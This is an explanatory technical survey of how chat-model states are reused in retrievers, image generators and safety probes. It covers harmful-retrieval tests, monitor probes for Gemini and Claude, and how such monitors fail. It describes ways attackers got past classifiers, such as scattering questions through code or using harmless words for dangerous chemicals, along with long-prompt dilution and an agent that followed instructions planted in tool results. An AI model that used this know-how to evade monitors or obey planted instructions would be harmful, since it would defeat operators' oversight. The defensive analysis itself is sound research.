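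A retriever finds the passages that best match a query. To build one from a chat model, developers have to reduce each text to a single vector, although the model's last layer produces one state per token. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, list the usual ways of doing this, which are to take the state at the last token, the mean over all tokens, or a weighted mean. This step is called pooling. For a text of $n$ tokens and a model of $L$ layers, the first two options are

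$$v = h_{L,n} \qquad \text{or} \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{L,i}$$

The pooled states of an ordinary chat model summarize text poorly, because the model was trained to predict the next token. *GRAN-TED* tested this by using pooled states to match each caption to the one true statement among four. Averaging the last-layer states of Qwen3-8B gave 39 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A small module trained to condense the same states reached 54 percent.

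Developers therefore train the model further with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. For a query $q$ and its matching passage $p^+$, a common version is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{p} e^{\cos(q,\,p)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over the matching passage and some non-matching ones, and $\tau$ is a small constant. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the matching passage has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the query, and two others have 0.5 and 0.2. The matching passage then gets 95 percent of the total and the loss is 0.05. If the matching passage and the 0.5 passage swapped scores, the loss would be 3.05.

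The loss depends only on which passage goes with which query. If the training data paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a passage that supplied them, the pair would count as a good match like any other.

Search software computes a vector for every passage in advance. For each query, it computes another vector and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar, normally a fixed number of them.

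### Harmful queries in six retrievers

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested how well retrievers find harmful material in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write a passage in answer to each of the 520 requests in AdvBench and used Llama Guard to check that the passages were harmful. They then mixed these passages with others from English Wikipedia and had six retrievers search the collection.

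Four of the six retrievers are built on large language models. Of these, LLM2Vec and Promptriever started from models with safety training. The table gives the percentage of queries for which each retriever ranked a correct passage first or in the top five. NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA are sets of ordinary factual questions.

| Retriever | Underlying model | Harmful queries, first | Harmful queries, top five | NaturalQuestions, first | TriviaQA, first | Any harmful passage ranked first |
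|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Smaller text encoder | 15.96 | 34.42 | 44.52 | 53.12 | 43.08 |
| Contriever | Smaller text encoder | 50.19 | 71.92 | 40.58 | 53.09 | 90.77 |
| LLM2Vec | Safety-trained language model | 61.35 | 81.92 | 50.91 | 66.62 | 99.04 |
| Promptriever | Safety-trained language model | 49.23 | 78.08 | 50.22 | 66.83 | 99.42 |
| NV-Embed | Language model | 59.04 | 78.46 | 59.61 | 72.29 | 97.50 |
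| BGE-en-icl | Language model | 52.69 | 78.46 | 62.66 | 74.65 | 93.85 |

BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over poorly to retrieval. Of the four retrievers built on language models, the two that use safety-trained models have the highest and lowest first-place scores, so the results show no sign of a benefit. However, the four differ in their underlying models and retrieval training, which could hide a small benefit. A stricter test would give a base model and its safety-trained version the same contrastive training and compare the two.

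Retrievers that follow instructions can also pick out very specific harmful material. The researchers generated ten passages for each of 50 of the requests, such as ten ways of making a bomb from different materials, and wrote a detailed query for each passage. Promptriever ranked the intended passage at 2.09 on average, where 0 is the top.

### Why running every layer does not produce a refusal

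Retrievers of this kind usually take their vector from the last layer, after all the layers that produce a refusal in a chat model have run, so taking the vector from too early a layer can't be the main explanation for these results. But the retriever doesn't turn the vector into words, and the search software has no rule for treating some vectors as refusals.

Contrastive training may have weakened the refusal signal, as other fine-tuning can. Even if the signal survived, it might not change the search results. Suppose it adds an amount $\alpha$ of a refusal direction $r$ to the query vector. The score of a passage $p$ becomes

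$$(q + \alpha r)\cdot p = q \cdot p + \alpha\,(r \cdot p)$$

If every passage has the same component along $r$, every score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Dividing by the query vector's length, as cosine similarity does, doesn't change the ranking either.

Harmfulness recognition could even make harmful passages easier to find. Suppose a harmless passage scores 0.72 for its topic and a harmful one scores 0.70, but only the harmful one has a component along the harmfulness direction. If that component is 0.5 and the query's component along the same direction is 0.4, multiplying the two adds 0.20 to the harmful passage's score, and it ranks first with 0.90 against 0.72. The last column of the table is consistent with this, since five of the six retrievers ranked some harmful passage first for more than 90 percent of the harmful queries. But Wikipedia contains few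 step-by-step instructions for crimes, so the harmful passages could also have ranked first because they matched the queries better in topic and style.

A search operator who wants to block harmful queries therefore has to add a component such as a query classifier. The operator can also remove harmful documents from the index so that the retriever cannot return them.

### How well the test represents real searches

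The harmful passages were easier to retrieve than real web pages would be. Mistral wrote each passage to answer the exact query the retrievers later received, so the passage and query probably share more wording than a query and a page by an unrelated author. BehnamGhader and colleagues also warn that retrievers may favour text written by language models. That bias could help the harmful passages outrank Wikipedia, but it can't explain how the retrievers chose the right one among 520 passages by the same model.

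In another respect, the test may understate the problem. AdvBench contains many near-duplicate requests, so a passage marked wrong may still have answered the query.

The paper describes retrievers' skill on harmful and ordinary queries as strongly correlated, but the table only partly supports this. Across the six retrievers, first-place scores on harmful queries have a correlation of 0.48 with those on NaturalQuestions and 0.66 with those on TriviaQA. BGE-en-icl does best on both sets of ordinary questions but comes third on the harmful ones. DPR beats Contriever on NaturalQuestions but finds only a third as many of the right harmful passages. The paper also states that all four retrievers built on language models outperform Contriever on harmful queries, but Promptriever falls slightly behind it in first-place accuracy. Better retrievers plausibly do find more harmful material in general,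 since both tasks require matching a query to a passage, but six retrievers are too few to show how close the link is.

Harmful search results can also affect a chat model that runs all its layers, because retrieval-augmented generation puts the retrieved passages into the model's prompt. When the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct ten passages chosen by NV-Embed, Llama Guard flagged 67.12 percent of its answers as harmful. In Li and Harris's tests, which did not include retrieved passages, the same model gave almost no unsafe answers to StrongREJECT requests. Some of the flagged answers may have added little to the instructions already in the prompt, but the model clearly lost much of its tendency to refuse.

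### How an image generator uses the encoder's vectors

Most current image generators start with random noise and remove it in steps, using the prompt as a guide. They usually take a vector for every token of the prompt instead of one pooled vector. *SPQR* (2025) describes how older models of this kind, such as Stable Diffusion, combine those vectors with the image:

$$A_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_\ell K_\ell^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + A_\ell V_\ell$$

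Here $h_\ell$ is the state of the image at layer $\ell$ of the generator. The network computes $Q_\ell$ from $h_\ell$, and $K_\ell$ and $V_\ell$ from the prompt vectors. Each part of the image therefore receives a weighted mix of information from the prompt's tokens. For example, the part that will show a hat can give most weight to the words "red hat".

The developers usually freeze the text encoder and train only the generator. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *DiT-Air*, a study of generator design at Apple, give a typical objective:

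$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_\theta(z_t, c, t) - (z_0 - \epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

The network $f_\theta$ receives a noisy image $z_t$, the prompt vectors $c$ and the noise level $t$, and learns to predict the difference between the clean image $z_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$. Its predictions are more accurate when the vectors help it recover the image the caption describes. If the vectors for violent captions also contained a refusal signal, the network would learn to ignore it or to use it as another clue that the image is violent.

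### The layers that FLUX.2 reads

FLUX.2 is a family of image generators from the German company Black Forest Labs. The Decoder reported at launch that the main model combines a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral with a separate transformer that generates the image. Hugging Face's *Flux2*, the documentation for a software version of the model, lists layers 10, 20 and 30 of the Mistral model as the default source of the prompt vectors. The smaller Klein models use layers 9, 18 and 27 of a Qwen3 model. For each token, the software joins the vectors from the three layers end to end, so the generator receives a vector three times as long as one layer's.

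The documentation does not give the number of layers in either language model. If they have the usual numbers for their types, 40 for the Mistral model and 36 for the Qwen3 model, both pipelines read the states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up.

On those totals, the top quarter of the language model doesn't affect the image. Weng and colleagues found that in chat models this quarter typically accounts for most of what the MLPs write toward refusal, so FLUX.2 probably leaves out much of the computation that produces a refusal. It keeps the recognition of harm, which probes can usually read well by the middle of a model.

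Token position also matters, because the state at each token in this type of language model depends only on that token and the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the end of the chat template, after the user's last word. FLUX.2 can pass on vectors for up to 512 tokens, but most of them come from the words of the description, before the model reaches the point of answering. A generator that read the last layer, as Qwen-Image does, would receive more of the late computation, but still mostly at these positions, and it would have no more training in how to respond to a refusal.

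Black Forest Labs trained its generator on the prompt vectors it now receives, whereas researchers in the LLaVA-1.5 experiments changed which image encoder layer they used without retraining the rest of the model. The lack of refusals in the Black Forest Labs system therefore doesn't need to be explained by a mismatch between the vectors and the generator's training.

### Why developers prefer middle layers

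Developers choose these layers for picture quality. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained 27 image generators that differed only in their text encoder or in how they used it. GPT-4o then judged how well the pictures matched 1,600 difficult prompts, such as ones involving counting or negation. Chen, Qian and colleagues compared layers of an in-house 56-layer language model on two other tests of prompt matching, GenEval and T2I CompBench. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

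| States used | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o score | 56-layer model, GenEval | 56-layer model, T2I CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | – | 68.1 | 49.4 |
| About halfway up | 0.725 | 71.7 | 50.2 |
| Three quarters of the way up | – | 71.6 | 50.1 |
| Last layer but one | 0.710 | – | – |
| Last layer | 0.675 | 72.6 | 48.6 |
| Halfway and three quarters, joined | – | 73.0 | 50.7 |
| All layers, normalised and averaged | 0.769 | – | – |

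Both papers suggest that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token and retain less of the broader meaning that an image generator needs. The Mistral results fit this explanation well, since the middle and last layers differ by 0.050, far more than the random variation of about 0.003 that the researchers report.

In the 56-layer model, the last layer was the best single layer on GenEval but the worst on T2I CompBench. Combining several layers did better than using any single one in both studies, so the evidence for combining layers is stronger than the evidence for using middle layers. *GRAN-TED* also supports combining layers. On its text-matching test, Qwen3-8B scored 53.6 percent with the last layer, 53.0 with the one before it, and 55.8 with a normalised average of all layers.

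The normalisation matters because hidden states tend to grow longer with depth. If a middle state has length 1 and a late one has length 10, a plain average mostly reflects the late one. Rescaling each state before averaging gives every layer comparable influence, and in Mistral-7B this raised the score from 0.731 to 0.769.

None of these tests counted harmful pictures, so a developer who followed them would choose the layers that best describe the scene without knowing how those layers affect safety.

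### When the encoder also rewrites the prompt

In an optional step, FLUX.2 uses a language model to expand the user's prompt into a more detailed description. The Mistral model that encodes prompts can also do this. When it does, it runs all its layers and generates text, so it could refuse.

If the Mistral model refused to rewrite a prompt, software that didn't check for refusals would encode "I can't help with that" like any other prompt, and the picture would probably have little to do with the request. The model's safety training could therefore stop a harmful picture when rewriting is on, but not when the model only supplies vectors.

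The model's refusal to rewrite a prompt would be a weak safeguard, because users could turn rewriting off. Hugging Face's version leaves it off unless the user sets a sampling temperature, and recommends 0.15. Its interface for Klein does not offer the setting. No published test seems to report how often the model refuses when rewriting prompts. It might refuse less often than a chat assistant, because its task is to improve a description rather than answer a request. If it did not refuse a harmful prompt, the detail it added could make the picture more explicit.

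### Whether an encoder's safety training affects the pictures

No published study seems to have measured how an encoder's refusal training affects harmful image generation in a controlled comparison. The nearest experiment tests a different kind of safety training. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator with three frozen text encoders: T5-Gemma, which is a language-model encoder; CLIP's text encoder; and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to remove unsafe content from its vectors. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, but the experiment did not use FLUX.2.

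They trained each combination on about eight million images, once including the 1.2 percent that were unsafe and once without them. They then generated 10,000 images per model, 90 percent of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and used an image classifier to judge the results.

| Text encoder | Unsafe pictures, filtered training data | Unsafe pictures, unfiltered training data |
|---|---|---|
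| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The comparison between CLIP and SafeCLIP is the most informative because the two share an architecture and produced pictures of nearly the same quality. With filtered data, SafeCLIP lowered the unsafe rate by about a third. Safety training in an encoder can therefore reduce harmful pictures even when the generator has learned to work with that encoder.

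Friedrich and colleagues also tried to remove an "unsafe direction" from the prompt vectors by projection, the same operation as ablating a refusal direction. This didn't lower the rate, which was 15.6 percent without the edit and 16.8 percent with it. Apparently, the generator could still produce unsafe images from the information left in the vector, or by combining harmless elements of its training images.

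These results provide little evidence about refusal training, because SafeCLIP's training changed the vectors that the generator receives. Refusal training sets a target only for the model's output text, so the middle-layer states can still represent a harmful scene as fully as before.

A direct test would need two generators trained in the same way, one with a base language model as its encoder and one with the safety-trained version. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained a pair close to this, using Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. With the last layer, the instruction-tuned version matched prompts slightly better, scoring 0.690 against 0.675. Sending harmful prompts to both generators would show whether the instruction-tuned encoder also changes the rate of harmful pictures, at least for the modest safety training that this version of Mistral received.

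Friedrich and colleagues gave the same prompts to 17 openly available image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Over roughly that period, developers moved from CLIP and T5 towards language models as encoders. This is weak evidence that the encoders' refusal training doesn't have a large effect on pictures, since a large effect might have lowered the rate. But newer generators also produce more realistic pictures, which could raise the measured rate, and their developers followed different safety policies.

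### Safeguards that act on the picture's inputs and outputs

Since the generator responds to the prompt vectors, one option is to train the encoder to change them. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, fine-tuned only the text encoder and left the generator alone. If $\tau$ is the original encoder and $\tau_s$ the new one, their training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\,\lVert \tau_s(P) - \tau(P)\rVert + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\,\big|\cos\big(\tau_s(P), \tau(P)\big)\big|$$

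The first term keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to the originals. The second pushes the vectors of unsafe prompts towards a right angle with the originals. For example, if an unsafe prompt's vector turns from (3, 4) to (4, −3), its length stays the same and the second term for that prompt falls to zero. Training used 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2.

The direction of the vector mattered much more than its length. In a separate test with changes of equal size, rotating the vectors of unsafe prompts removed 99.3 percent of the nudity a detector found in the pictures, while lengthening them removed 35.7 percent.

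In Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed between 98.7 and 99.4 percent of detected nudity on four sets of handwritten or caption-based prompts, and at least 98.4 percent under three jailbreak attacks. It also changed harmless pictures much less than six other methods did. Its pictures scored about 0.21 on a measure of visual difference from the originals, where 0 means identical, while the other methods scored at least 0.50. On five other Stable Diffusion-type models, SafeText removed somewhat less of the detected nudity, but still more than 90 percent.

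Hu and colleagues tested only sexual content and nudity. Two of the three attacks searched for prompts using a substitute encoder, and only the third adapted its prompts to the protected model. An attacker who could examine the modified encoder might do better. If the model is openly released, a user could also restore the original encoder.

Other methods change the text encoder, its output or the image generator. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) also trains the text encoder. In its tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, it had the lowest average rate of harmful pictures among the methods compared. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, leave the encoder's weights unchanged and adjust the prompt vectors during generation. At each adjustment, they estimate the final picture, score its safety and move the vectors to improve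 the score. The safeguard therefore responds to the emerging picture as well as the prompt. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) intervenes inside the generator, which also covers edits to user-supplied pictures.

Filters can work outside both models. A prompt filter classifies the user's text before encoding and can block the request before any computation is used to generate a picture, but users can evade it by describing the same scene in words it doesn't flag. An image filter classifies the finished picture, so rewording the prompt doesn't help unless it also changes the picture. Its decisions depend on what its designers count as unsafe. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four image classifiers on the output of one generator, the share of pictures flagged as unsafe ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent.

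Developers can also filter the generator's training images to limit what it learns to depict. Filtering lowered unsafe output by about four percentage points in each encoder comparison, with no measurable loss of quality. But further training can undo this reduction. Fine-tuning on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output by 8.7 points for the generator with T5-Gemma and 9.4 points for the one with SafeCLIP.

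The risks section of the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* opens with a commitment to responsible practice. The protection a developer's measures give depends partly on the policy behind them. Friedrich and colleagues note that a released model can meet a policy aimed at illegal content, such as sexual images of children or intimate images made without consent, and still produce many pictures that a broader definition would count as unsafe. They also point out that users of openly released models can remove filters that run alongside the generator, while changes to the generator's own training are harder to bypass.

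## Probes that screen traffic from inside deployed models

A probe can detect a model's recognition of harm whether or not the model refuses, so it can screen requests for search engines and image generators as well as chat products. If the blocking threshold is 0.8 and a request scores 0.93, ordinary software can block the request even if the model was about to answer it. This helps most when a model recognizes that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse it, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' tests with persuasion-style jailbreaks.

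Middle layers are useful because a probe can usually detect harm by that depth, before much of the computation that produces a refusal. A system that never runs its upper layers can still use a probe halfway up. The advantage is smaller when the full model runs, because a probe on the last layer also scores the prompt before the model writes a word. Reading at half depth then saves computation only on the few requests that the software blocks.

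### One middle layer of Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The team chose monitoring because current training does not make models refuse reliably enough. A second language model could check every request, but one as capable as Gemini might double the cost. A probe instead reuses states that Gemini has already computed.

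Cyberattacks are hard to screen for because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to defend one. The harmless test prompts include questions about how past break-ins worked and requests to check code for weaknesses.

The probes read one layer from the middle of the model. If $x_j$ is the state at token $j$ of a prompt with $n$ tokens, the simplest probe scores each token and takes the mean:

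$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose harmless tokens score −2 and the tokens of a harmful passage score 8. A 20-token prompt with ten harmful tokens gets a mean of 3. The same ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt give a mean of −1.9, close to the −2 of a completely harmless prompt.

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so the dilution can be far worse. Kramár and colleagues built long test prompts by surrounding requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The mean-pooled probe missed 99.1 percent of the attacks in long prompts.

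An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but it has a similar problem. If each harmful token counted 100 times as much as a harmless one, ten of them among 900,000 would still have only about 0.1 percent of the total weight. This probe missed 87.9 percent of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' own description of its fault as raising too many alarms on long prompts.

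Their alternative, MultiMax, uses the highest score instead of a mean. A small network first converts each state $x_j$ into a vector $y_j$. Each of $H$ scoring vectors $v_h$, called heads, then picks out the token that scores highest, and the probe adds up the results:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

With one head and the scores from the example, both prompts get 8, and extra harmless text no longer hides the harmful passage.

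However, extra text can now cause false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores 8, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 1 percent chance of containing such a token, and a 900,000-token prompt almost certainly contains one. This could explain why one 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82.1 percent of the harmless long prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise that takes a weighted average of the token scores in every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, a single score of 8 among nine scores of −2 gives an average of −1, while a harmful passage of ten tokens that each score 8 gives an average of 8.

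### Traffic unlike the training data

Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They set the thresholds on separate data and tested the probes on nine datasets that differed from both the training and threshold data. Besides the long prompts, these included ordinary coding requests, conversations that slowly turn malicious, and harmful requests wrapped in publicly known jailbreaks. For the dataset they call adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, and another model checked that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers.

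| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
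| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (ten-token averages) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Changing how the probe combines its token scores fixed most of the problem with long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the states for such long prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory. Neither change helped much against multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe still missed more than a quarter of them.

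The weighted error in the last column counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, because real attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts, and at that rate it would raise about 7,000 false alarms. Even if it caught 90 of the 100 attacks, only about one alarm in 80 would be real.

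Kramár and colleagues say they weight missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, but their published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 3.1 percent. They also write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested, but on their own overall measure its error of 2.50 percent is higher than that of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would be fairer to say that a probe comes close to a large model's accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

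The probe missed 42.5 percent of adaptive attacks, about twice as many as Flash, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. The attacks in this test set were only weakly adaptive, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once and got no feedback from the probe. A more elaborate version, in which the attacking model revised its prompts after each attempt, did not do significantly better. In general, an attacker who can learn which prompts a monitor blocks may find others that the monitor allows and the model still answers.

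### Sending the doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade uses the cheap probe for most requests and an expensive classifier for the rest. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

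For example, with thresholds of −1 and 4, a prompt scoring −3 passes, one scoring 2 goes to the language model, and one scoring 6 raises an alarm.

A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so Flash must have checked only about one prompt in 50, if those prompts were of typical length. Sending Flash about 8 percent of the prompts lowered the error further. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade at least matches Flash.

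A cascade can beat Flash, its more accurate component, apparently because the two classifiers make different mistakes. In the table, the probe missed fewer of the long attacks and known jailbreaks, while Flash missed fewer of the multi-turn and adaptive attacks. Using Flash for every prompt would lose the cases where the probe was right and Flash was wrong.

However, the cascade misses any attack that scores below the lower threshold, because the language model never examines it, even if the model would easily have detected the harm.

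### Probes on every layer of Claude

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has the same general structure but screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a question through computer code for the model to reassemble, and past the reply classifier by having the model use harmless words for dangerous chemicals.

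A prompt and its reply can each look harmless alone but be harmful together, so the newer classifiers evaluate both as the model writes the reply. Google DeepMind's probes classify only the prompt.

Anthropic's probe is linear, but it reads all the layers at once. At each token $t$, it joins the states from every layer end to end and computes one score:

$$z_t = w \cdot [h_{1,t};\, h_{2,t};\, \dots;\, h_{L,t}] + b$$

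This still takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

A single odd token could stop a harmless reply, so the system smooths the scores. During training, it averages them over 16 tokens. In use, it keeps a running average:

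$$s_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the running average is −2. One token scoring 8 raises it only to −1, but ten such tokens in a row raise it to 4.5. The software stores only one number between tokens, whereas a true 16-token average would need the last 16 scores.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text raises another problem, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same chemistry question, and only one of them go on to a weapon. Standard training would push the score for the shared opening towards "50 percent harmful", although the opening itself is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

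$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1. If three positions in an exchange have smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last gets 99.7 percent of the weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation also gets a heavy weight, which is appropriate because one alarm stops the rest of the reply.

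In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks on the system, the probe did best with both smoothing and weighting and worst with neither.

### Which layers to read

Cunningham and colleagues also trained probes on fewer layers of Claude Sonnet 4. About 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all the layers, and more succeeded with every smaller selection. For a model that runs in full, the best choice they found was therefore to read every layer, since the extra layers add almost no computation.

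This is consistent with the evidence that probes can already detect harm at a model's middle layers. A probe on one layer may separate blatant requests from harmless ones almost perfectly and still miss disguised attacks that a combination of layers would reveal. The comparison between few and many layers also doesn't show which single layer is best. Kramár and colleagues used one middle layer, but their results come from another model and another kind of harm, so the two papers don't show whether Gemini's probe would improve if it read more layers.

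Anthropic had tried a different way of reusing a model's representations in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that work focused on classifiers built from the last several layers of a network, which can transform a state further before classifying it. A classifier that uses more layers takes its input from earlier in the network and needs more computation. For a 40-layer model, running a separate copy of the last four layers would add about a tenth of a full pass, far more than a linear probe. The 2025 work also introduced the running average for probe scores and studied cascades, both of which the newer system uses. The move from late-layer networks to a linear probe on all layers suggests that such a probe can read much of what a classifier needs directly from the model's layers, provided that the training loss suits the task.

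### Escalation, cost and red-teaming

In Anthropic's production design, the probe cannot refuse anything by itself. It scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends those above a threshold to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −4, the combined score is −0.7, so the classifier's score can outweigh a weak warning from the probe. Combining the scores worked better in tests than using either alone. The probe's scores also matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other, which suggests the model's internal states provide some information that the other classifiers don't extract from the text.

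Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment in December 2025, scoring real traffic in parallel with the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of all exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal.

They also paid people to attack each version of the system. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

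| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

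The clearest result is the saving in compute. The system with the probe uses about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. Its refusal rate is well below the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers, but slightly above the rates of the two intermediate systems.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Cunningham and colleagues call this version the most robust of the four systems. The counts are too small to show that it is safer than the cascade without a probe. Even if both were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one vulnerability about half the time. The results do support the claim that a system that uses much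 less compute held up about as well.

Failure to find a universal attack also does not prove that none exists. Testers in the paid programme found none against the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Automated attacks have since become a standard part of Anthropic's own testing. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic has met its goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matches all the participants in its bug bounties combined. The company made this comparison on its classifiers for biological weapons.

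### From a good score to a usable alarm

Both companies set their thresholds to keep false alarms very rare. Research papers on probes more often report AUC, which isn't tied to any one threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines how much AUC results can differ from results at a threshold with few false alarms.

A probe can have a high AUC and still miss every unsafe request at the threshold an operator needs. Suppose that a probe scores 100 safe requests and ten unsafe ones. Six of the safe requests score higher than all the unsafe ones, and the other 94 score lower than all of them, so the AUC is 0.94. If the operator can tolerate only five false alarms, the threshold has to be above the score of every unsafe request, and the probe catches none of them.

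Gao found almost exactly this with an AI agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The agent's tools returned results containing planted instructions, and a probe on its internal states predicted with an AUC of 0.92 whether it would carry them out. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent produced 19 to 20 percent. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, which makes this a harsher test than ordinary use. The result is also imprecise, because Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance and the test produced only 38.

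Monitors did better on two simpler tasks, though still less well than one would expect from their AUCs. Monitors that combined the model's states with the visible text to recognise high-stakes requests had an AUC of 0.957 and caught 64 percent of those requests at the 5 percent setting. For predicting refusals, the figures were 0.935 and 72 percent.

Gao separates three claims that a probe result might support. The weakest is that the states contain readable information about the target, which requires the probe to rank new examples well. A stronger claim is that the probe adds something to a good classifier that reads the same text. That comparison matters because the model computes its states from the text, so a probe cannot have more information than an ideal reader of that text. It can only make the information easier to use, or usable with less computation.

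The strongest claim is that the score can support an alarm. For that, the operator has to fix the threshold before the test, measure the false alarms that actually result, and show that the calibration data resemble the traffic in deployment. The operator also has to define what counts as one case. If a probe raises a false alarm on 5 percent of an agent's steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

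$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

This comes to 40 percent for a task with ten steps and 64 percent for one with twenty. An operator who pays a reviewer for each interrupted task needs to know the error rate per task, which can be high even when the rate per step is low. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this mistake by calibrating their streaming classifiers on whole exchanges, although the probe produces a score at every token.

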